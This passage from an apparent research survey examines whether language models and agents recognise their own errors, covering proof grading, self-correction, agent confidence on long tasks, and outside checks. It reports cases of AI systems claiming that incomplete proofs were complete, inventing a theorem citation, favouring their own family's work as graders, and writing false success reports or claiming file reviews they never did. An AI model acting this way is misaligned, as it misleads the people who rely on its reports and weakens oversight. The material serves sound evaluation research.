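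The researchers then had three of the models grade the proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution. The table gives average total scores for four of the models.

| Author of the proofs | Experts' score | o3-mini's score | Claude 3.7's score | o4-mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
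| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs more than 20 times the experts' score, but it was almost as generous to Claude 3.7's. Claude 3.7 was similarly generous to both. These two models mostly failed to recognise bad proofs, whoever had written them.

o4-mini, the best solver of the three graders, did much better on other companies' proofs. Its scores for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 were close to the experts'. But it gave its own proofs twice the experts' score and o3-mini's 12 times. Petrov and colleagues estimated that it gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points as a result of bias. Its greater skill had made it a good judge of some proofs, but not of its own.

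In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 35 out of 42 (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). The five full solutions account for all 35 points, so the sixth problem earned nothing. People sometimes cite the model as having declined the problem it couldn't solve, but the score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a confident wrong proof, since both would have earned zero.

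More recent models are still imperfect graders. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the same USA olympiad problems, planted errors in them to make 48 test solutions, and compared models' marks with experts'. They measured agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

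Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives mark i and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance. The weight w makes large disagreements count more. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76, while the best model reached only 0.53 without a reference solution. No model reached 0.70 even with a solution and a marking scheme. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 0.7 too few. Today's best models may do better. The planted errors came from people, so this test measures how well models find errors in general rather than how well they find their own.

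A grader's strictness depends heavily on the procedure. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) graded the 2026 USA olympiad with three model judges and took the lowest mark if they agreed within one point, because such judges "tend to be overly generous". People then reviewed every solution. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a model judged each step separately and rejected the whole proof if any step failed. It tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant. As with rescaling confidence, making a grader stricter or more lenient doesn't by itself make it better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

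### A model's own errors and other people's

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models overlook errors because the errors are their own. It showed models the same error either as part of their own output or as someone else's. On average, 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's. This blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

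*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would leave it at about 7%. Most of these models could therefore find the error but didn't check for it unprompted. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that their training data had too few examples of writers correcting themselves. Reasoning models often write words like "Wait" without being prompted, so this blind spot is probably smaller for them.

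The experiment isolates the effect of who appears to have made the error, but the models did not make these errors themselves. A model's own error may be harder for it to find because whatever caused the error is still present during the check. Suppose a model checks answers by solving the problem again and comparing the results. On one problem, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. Even if it doesn't favour its own work, it will accept its own wrong answer 70% of the time but always reject a different wrong answer from another model.

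Studies of real errors find this pattern. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for how strict each checker was and how readily checkers accepted each model's errors. The paper notes that shared blind spots or a familiar style of answer could contribute.

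*When Does Verification Pay Off?* also found that models were more likely to accept wrong solutions when these came from themselves or their own model family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from checks by another family. A different developer's model is therefore a better choice for a second opinion, although models from different developers also share some errors.

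### Research mathematics and physics

The best evidence on wrong proofs at the frontier comes from an exercise that began with *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten unpublished research questions. The more formal second round, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), gave ten new problems to four AI systems and had at least two expert referees assess each proof. Of the 39 proofs, 17 were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19.

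The editors' summaries of the 22 unsuccessful cases describe only four clear admissions that the proof was incomplete. Two came from a Princeton system whose controlling software had inserted some disclaimers after a fault, so the models themselves may have made fewer than four.

Three of the systems relied mainly on the same model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. OpenAI entered it without additional software, while a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus and another from UCLA built systems that called it repeatedly. On a metric geometry problem that none of the three solved, the model without additional software quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove, and attributed the theorem to a paper that doesn't contain it. The ETH system made partial progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the result.

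On a problem about equations with random noise, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used on its own, presented a proof as complete, but the proof depended on a misquoted theorem. The UCLA system flagged a gap in its own proof, and the ETH system solved the problem by a new method.

The prompts and budgets could explain these results. OpenAI's prompt told the model not to return until it had a complete proof, which discouraged an honest partial answer. The other systems also spent much more on checking and repeated attempts. The ETH system's work on the geometry problem cost $951, against $10 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. But systems built on the same model openly admitted a gap in one case and invented a theorem in the other, so a false claim of success doesn't prove that the model couldn't recognise the gap.

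The referees often found that the proofs covered routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. In the proof with the misquoted theorem, the model correctly identified the "key point" but relied on the wrong citation to establish it, without recognising that its argument failed there.

Errors have also survived in more recent work. Liu reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days, it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14. Liu also reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in a number theory paper in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real, found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose the examples, so they don't show how often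 it does better.

However, a model that disagrees with an expert isn't always wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

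As on Humanity's Last Exam, some apparent errors were therefore mistakes in the answer key. Wrong answers marked as correct are harder to detect. The researchers found the experts' errors by rechecking answers that differed from Astra's, so they would have missed any error that Astra and an expert both made.

Astra could also write and run programs, whereas the models in Huang and colleagues' experiments had to rely on rereading their own reasoning. Without web access, Astra failed on three more problems, two of which it wrongly rejected as impossible. Such a reply is a false claim about the problem, though a user might mistake it for a sensible refusal.

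### What machine-checked proofs and tests leave unchecked

A formal proof removes the need to trust the model's judgement of its own steps. The model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, however confident the model is. The rejection also shows which part of the proof the model needs to revise.

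The kernel can't check that the formal statement means what people intended. If a definition is slightly wrong, a valid proof may establish a different result, perhaps a much easier one. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. According to Liu, critics questioned whether its formal statement matched the informal one.

Proofs in ordinary language can have the same fault. Two of the 21 *ProofCouncil* results that mathematicians assessed were correct solutions to easier versions of the problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) therefore includes a separate check of whether the statement in a proof matches the original problem.

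For programs, the usual check is a test suite, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Unlike a formal proof, it covers only those inputs. If a program fails on a share f of all inputs, its chance of passing n tests drawn at random is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. Tests that people or models write are not random and can miss unusual inputs the author didn't think of.

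If the same model writes the program and the tests, it may misread the task the same way in both. The program will then pass every test and still do the wrong thing. Someone has to compare the tests with what the user wanted, just as someone has to compare a formal statement with the original problem. The model's confidence can't replace this comparison, which is usually far less work than checking the whole program or proof.

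## Do agents know when a long task is beyond them?

An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. At each step it reads the state of the task, takes an action such as opening a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose the next action. The model's confidence before it starts matters more for these tasks than for single questions, because a failed attempt can waste hours of work or cause damage.

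Long tasks also magnify small errors in an agent's estimate of its own success rate. Suppose a task has 20 steps, one failure ruins it, and the agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time. It will finish 36% of such tasks (0.95²⁰). If it assumes a success rate of 98% per step, it will expect to finish 67%. An overestimate of three percentage points per step becomes one of 31 points for the whole task.

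Real agents can often repair a failed step, but their success rate is still much higher on individual steps than on whole tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine recent models on coding tasks that require the agent to keep building on its own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, passed 56.8% of the individual steps but got full marks at every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries. Many of these tasks are therefore at the limit of its ability.

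### Estimates before the work starts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on how models judge their chances of success. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families saw 1,140 short Python programming tasks and estimated how likely they were to solve each one in a single attempt. The instructions warned that predicting success and then failing would have serious consequences. The models then attempted the tasks in separate conversations.

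Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and also seemed to have higher AUROCs. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, though several of them had higher AUROCs than most Claude models.

Those tasks take a single step. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked for estimates on real agent work, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository from the command line. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading open model, with two 9-billion-parameter models. Each model saw only the task description before giving its estimate.

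| Model | Easier set: success / overconfidence | Harder set: success / overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% / 13 points | 62% / 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% / 22 points | 32% / 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% / 38 points | 22% / 41 points |

Confidence fell by roughly 8 or 9 points for every 10-point fall in success from the easier set to the harder one, compared with 5.6 points on LifeEval. These models' main fault was overconfidence on both sets.

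The estimates were still of little use. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly worse than the score of about 0.20 it would have got by always predicting its average success rate of 73%. The small models did much worse than that rule. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Suvarna and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a weak model is as confident as a strong one.

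### Nine contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts, one at a time. Each contract was a programming task that earned the model $1 if its code worked and cost it $1 if the code failed. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. Its earlier decisions, code and results remained in its context.

Half of the contracts were for tasks that all the models had solved before, and half for tasks that they had all failed. (For two newer models, the researchers replaced tasks that didn't fit.) If a model accepts a share h of the tasks it can do and a share f of those it can't, its average profit per contract in dollars is

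profit = 0.5 × h − 0.5 × f

A model that accepts everything has h = f = 1 and earns nothing, because its gains and losses cancel. A model that declines everything also earns nothing, and one with perfect judgement earns 50 cents.

This test is easier than one at the limit of a model's ability, because it leaves out every task that some models solved and others didn't. A model should be able to do well on it using only the sense of difficulty it shares with other models.

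GPT-4.1 barely changed its confidence or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn considerably more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. At the end, every model still predicted success more than half the time, although it could complete only half of the tasks.

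The profitable models had not become much better at telling the two types of task apart. Their AUROCs rose only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's didn't rise at all. Profit can grow anyway, as an invented example shows. A model sees 50 tasks it can do and 50 it can't, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It states 90% confidence for 40 of the tasks it can do and 25 of those it can't, and 70% for the rest. If it accepts every task, it makes no profit, but if it accepts only the tasks at 90%, it gains $40 and loses $25, for a profit of $15. Its AUROC is 0.65 in both cases, because only the threshold for accepting has changed.

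Barkan and colleagues also found that, for nearly all contracts, the models' decisions fitted their stated confidence, with a model accepting above some threshold and declining below it. With equal gains and losses, a model maximising its average profit would use a threshold of 50%. The models' thresholds were higher, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. At a threshold of 80%, for example, a model behaves as if losing a dollar mattered four times as much as gaining one.

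Another possible explanation is that the models had learned to discount their stated confidence. A model that has learned that its stated 80% means about 50% should also decline anything below 80%, even if it isn't risk-averse. Its decisions would then reflect better self-knowledge than its stated confidence does. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The instructions also encouraged caution by telling the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

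In both experiments the researchers turned reasoning off, so that the models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances of success. The results are therefore little evidence about an agent that can think at length before accepting a job.

### Noticing a poor performance

Barkan and colleagues told the models whether each piece of code had worked, but in ordinary use a model often has to detect its own poor performance. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on this ability. In one study, chatbots and people guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches showed. In another, they judged whether the correct answer to each of 22 trivia questions was above or below a given number, and received no feedback. They estimated their total scores before and after each task.

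| Task | Who | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
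| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognised about one of the 20 sketches but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel), Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the research, concluded that only people could adjust their expectations after a task.

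That fairly describes the sketches but not the trivia. On the trivia, both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their real scores, while people's estimates moved further from theirs and ended below the 11 right answers that guessing would produce. Whether a chatbot revises its confidence sensibly seems to depend on the model and the task.

Confidence in individual answers again behaved differently from these totals. On the sketches, the AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. Gemini's figure is uncertain because it rests on only about 28 right answers out of 600, but its confidence may have partly tracked which guesses were better, even though its estimate of its total score was absurd.

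### Confidence during a long task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent estimates its chance of success better as it gets to know a task. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real code repository. They tested ten models, this time including some that could reason. After every tool call, up to 70, they asked the agent for its chance of eventually succeeding, and they asked again after it submitted its work.

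The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so their AUROC improved at first. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting value. Several recovered when they reflected on the submitted work. Most of the OpenAI models' AUROCs rose during the task, but GPT-4o was the only model of the ten to become much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

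The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied slightly later models on 100 harder repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had a separate copy of each model estimate the agent's chances of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, the copy could only read the repository. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished code without running it.

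| Model | Actual success | Predicted after review | AUROC before | AUROC after review | AUROC after searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them worse at it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassured them. But with 100 tasks, none of the differences between the AUROCs is statistically reliable. An agent that could run tests on its code might judge it better than these models did.

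Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the drop was almost the same for good and bad code, so simply rescaling its original estimates would have worked at least as well. For the other two models, confidence dropped more on bad code, though the difference could be chance. In one case, a reviewer without that instruction gave a one-line fix 85% confidence because it looked like the surrounding code. A reviewer told to look for bugs found that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix 25%.

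In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the task to 17% at three quarters, whereas the confidence of Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models rose as they worked. The difference may come from who was judging, since an outside reviewer sees half-finished code while the agent may know what it plans to do next. Neither change helped much to predict whether the agent would succeed. Opus's estimate fell by about the same amount whether the agent went on to succeed or fail.

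In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why estimates during a task are so poor. They asked five open models for their confidence at each step of long research tasks, most of which involved searching the web. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of the task, but no more than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at the 90% point.

The agents often abandoned one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with answers that are hard to find online, they did this at least once in 87% of attempts, and 8.5 times per attempt on average. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% when it combined the clues and found the right man. Its early doubts were reasonable, but they concerned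 searches that were no longer relevant once it had found him.

This suggests that confidence during a task is a better guide to the current approach than to the final result. Li and colleagues found that letting an agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence was low, worked better than interrupting it midway.

The final AUROC of 0.85 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 for reviews of finished code. Research questions like these are easier to check, because a right answer has to match every clue. Some agents probably also ran out of tool calls without finding an answer, which is easy to recognise as a failure. The code reviewers had to predict whether plausible code would pass tests they couldn't see.

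Even when training improves an agent's forecasts of its own success, they may mostly reflect how difficult the task is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* found that its trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was much worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed. Much of the apparent predictive ability in recorded attempts also came from timing. In two of three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output had a higher AUROC than the agent's confidence (0.79 against 0.68, and 0.86 against 0.72).

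An agent's calibration also depends on the set-up around the model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find and operate specialist scientific software. Giving them more information about the task improved their calibration. Asking them to verify their answers had little effect on how much they checked, but giving them a dedicated checking tool changed this substantially.

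### Stopping to ask

An agent that can't judge its chances as a percentage might still stop and ask for help at the right moments. Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy covered 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. As goals became more complex, Claude asked for clarification more often and people interrupted it more often, but Claude's questions increased faster, according to the study's captions as reprinted by MarketNews. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

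Cosmic takes this as a sign that agents recognise their own uncertainty. Claude's reasons for stopping only partly support that. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. The first and last of these mainly concern what the user wants, and an agent could be excellent at noticing ambiguous instructions without recognising that it can't do the task.

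Complex goals also leave more open to interpretation, so Claude would ask more questions as complexity rises even if it couldn't judge its own ability. Comparing the number of questions with the number of human interruptions doesn't show whether it can, because people interrupt for other reasons, most often to supply missing technical context. A better test would compare tasks of similar complexity and check whether Claude asks more often on those it would otherwise fail.

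### Reports on finished work

People who give an agent a long task often read only its final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 such reports from real coding sessions against records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

An agent may falsely claim success because it doesn't know that the work failed, or because it knows and doesn't say so. Only the first is a failure of self-knowledge, and one of Yang and colleagues' cases appears to be an example. An agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user complained, the agent looked again and found that its code was discarding every database command because each block of commands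 began with a comment. Nothing suggests that the agent knew about this fault when it wrote its report.

In other cases, the agent already has the evidence. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the reviews. All the files would have fitted into each model's working memory. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, 68% of the reviews were incomplete, and in 80% of those the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. The table shows five of the models.

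| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |

Agents that wrongly claimed to have reviewed every file missed the planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had reviewed every file.

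These agents didn't need to judge a difficult piece of work, because their own records listed the files they had opened. But an agent may write "I reviewed all the files" without checking that list, because reports of this kind usually include such a sentence. Researchers could test whether it knew the claim was false by asking, just before it wrote the report, whether it had opened a particular file. If it answered no and then claimed a full review, it would have known and not said so. Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent, and their results are compatible with either carelessness or deliberate misreporting.

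Anthropic tests whether a model's summary of its coding work is honest about failures. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the share of dishonest summaries was 4.6%, against 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026). This drop between models released in the same year suggests that training can make models much more honest about failures they are able to report.

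The improvement didn't carry over to the file reviews, where Fable 5 gave a misleading account of three quarters of its incomplete work. This may be because a failed test or an error message is hard to overlook when summarising code, whereas nothing reminds the agent of a file it never opened. If so, Fable 5 had become more honest about the failures it noticed without getting much better at noticing them. Anthropic may also have trained the model on situations closer to its own test than to the file reviews.

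Admissions of failure appear to be much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had models build and improve other agents, compared the models' final reports with the records of their work. The records didn't support nine of the reports, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. Several said that the code worked although the model had never run the final version. Another 21 reports admitted that the work was partly unfinished or had failed, and the records contradicted none of them.

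## How far can a model's own uncertainty serve as a safety signal in frontier work?

A model's own uncertainty could help people decide which outputs to review, when an agent should stop, and which model should get a task. A developer could also offer it as evidence that a system is safe. These uses need different kinds of self-knowledge.

If a reviewer has time to check 100 of 1,000 outputs, the model only needs good discrimination, meaning that it can rank the outputs by how likely they are to be wrong. Deciding how many outputs to check also requires calibration, because that decision depends on how many errors would remain in the unchecked outputs.

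An agent deciding whether to go on needs calibration too. Suppose finishing a task is worth $100 and a failed attempt does $900 of damage. The agent should continue only if its chance of success is at least 90%. If it continues because it estimates 90%, but succeeds only 70% of the time, it loses an average of $200 per task. The agent also has to act on its estimate. The models in the contract experiment mostly did, and Barkan and colleagues attribute their poor decisions to optimistic estimates.

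Choosing between models is harder, because their confidence has to be on the same scale and reflect what each model in particular can do. If two models both become less confident on the same hard questions, their confidence doesn't show which of them to use. Moran and Whiting list abstention, weighted voting and routing tasks between models as uses that assume a model knows its own abilities. Their results count most against routing, since confidence that reflects difficulty shared across models still helps somewhat in deciding when to abstain. A record of each model's results on similar tasks is probably a better basis for routing.

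The most demanding use of a model's uncertainty is as evidence of safety, where it matters which error rate a developer reports. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance of releasing a wrong answer from the error rate among released answers. If a model answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 20 of those 50 wrong, the first rate is 2% and the second is 40%.

A clean test record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A system with no failures in 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, and the rate could be higher under conditions the trials didn't cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

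### One filter, two kinds of work

Suppose a model is highly confident on 80% of the tasks it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. A team accepts the confident outputs and holds back the rest. The table shows what happens on 1,000 familiar tasks and 1,000 frontier tasks.

| | Familiar tasks | Frontier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong before filtering | 900 / 100 | 300 / 700 |
| Accepted | 770 | 590 |
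| Wrong among the accepted | 50 (6.5%) | 350 (59%) |
| Held back | 230 | 410 |
| Wrong among those held back | 50 (22%) | 350 (85%) |

The model's self-knowledge is the same in both columns, with an AUROC of 0.65. The difference comes from how often it succeeds. High confidence is 1.6 times as common on right outputs as on wrong ones (80% against 50%), so it multiplies the odds that an output is right by 1.6:

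odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (0.8 / 0.5)

High confidence raises the odds that an output is right from 9 to 14.4 on familiar tasks and from 0.43 to 0.69 on frontier tasks, where a confident output is still more likely to be wrong than right. Cutting the error rate among accepted frontier outputs to 10% would require high confidence to be 21 times as common on right outputs as on wrong ones. A model that was confident on 80% of its successes could then be confident on only about 4% of its failures.

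Low confidence, on the other hand, becomes more informative on frontier tasks. A reviewer checking held-back outputs finds one error for every 4.6 checks on familiar tasks and one for every 1.2 on frontier tasks. Base rates may therefore partly explain why agents' admissions of failure are so much more reliable than their claims of success. At the frontier, low confidence is a good reason to reject or recheck a model's work, but high confidence does not justify skipping the check.

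Discrimination may well be worse on frontier tasks than on familiar ones, but the example assumes it is equally good.

### Thresholds set on familiar tasks

A team might hope to avoid this problem by choosing its threshold with a method that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The best known is conformal prediction, which turns a model's confidence into a set of possible answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give the guarantee as

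P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the user will tolerate, such as 10%.

For multiple-choice questions, the procedure starts with questions whose answers are known. Each question's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option. With 99 such questions and α at 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the procedure scores each option the same way and returns the set of options that score no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, for example, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. A set of five options shows that the model is unsure, but an answer might need no review if its set has only one option.

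If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

The guarantee holds only on average across questions. A method that covers the right answer for 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones meets a 90% target on an equal mix, but not on hard questions alone. The guarantee also depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the old and new questions could be shuffled together without changing the probabilities. This assumption fails if the new questions are harder in a way that affects the scores.

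Lin and colleagues set thresholds for 16 open models on one school or university subject and applied them to another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For every model, coverage (the share of answer sets that contain the correct answer) fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half. To correct this, they gave more weight to questions from the first subject that resembled those from the second. This raised coverage for all the models, with only slightly larger sets. But if few questions are similar, the sets have to grow until they rule out almost no answers.

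Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied a related method that decides whether a model should answer or abstain. They set thresholds meant to keep errors among the answers below 10%, using science questions split equally among easy, medium and hard. When half of the new questions were hard, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix didn't change. They had used the model's own confidence to define "hard", so the result was partly built in. When they used another model's confidence instead, the three models tested exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials. A threshold set only on easy questions gave Qwen an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones.

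Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty worked much better. But a single threshold did about as well when Salem and colleagues made it strict enough that the model answered equally few questions. Most of the benefit came from answering fewer questions, and it is hard to know how many fewer without marked examples of the new work.

Those examples may not exist at the frontier. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, a team needs at least 29 answers, all correct, because a model with a 10% error rate would get 28 in a row right 5.2% of the time and 29 in a row right 4.7% of the time. The two rounds of First Proof, the test of research mathematics, contain only 20 questions in total. On a harder academic test, two of Salem and colleagues' models got more than 56% of the questions wrong. No threshold met the limit for these models, so they would have had to decline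 every question.

The guarantee can fail even on the same questions if the model runs differently. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the numerical precision of eight small models and their temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. For one deployment setting on that same academic test, average coverage was 90.2% when the threshold came from matching settings and 63.9% when it came from mismatched ones. The effect varied a good deal, and some mismatches made coverage too high. In Salem and colleagues' experiments, asking Qwen to reason before answering, while keeping an old threshold, raised its error rate from 7.3% to 20.3%.

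All of these models are small and most of the tests are multiple-choice, so the sizes of the drops may not apply to frontier systems. But the mathematical point still applies to them. A guarantee from familiar work doesn't cover unfamiliar work unless someone can show that the two are alike in the respects that affect the scores.

### What outside checks miss

If confidence can't guarantee quality on new work, people need evidence from elsewhere. Each of the usual checks has its own blind spot.

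| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | Guesses that change between attempts | A wrong answer the model gives every time |
| A second model | Errors peculiar to the first | Errors both models make |
| Software tests | Failures on the inputs tried | Other failures, and code written only to pass |
| Machine-checked proof | Steps that don't follow | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
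| Expert review | Misread goals and faulty assumptions | Errors beyond the expert's knowledge or time |

Agreement among repeated answers remains informative on unfamiliar questions, but confident errors pass it. A second model seems to offer a way around this, provided that the two models fail on different questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both models accept as

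p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%.

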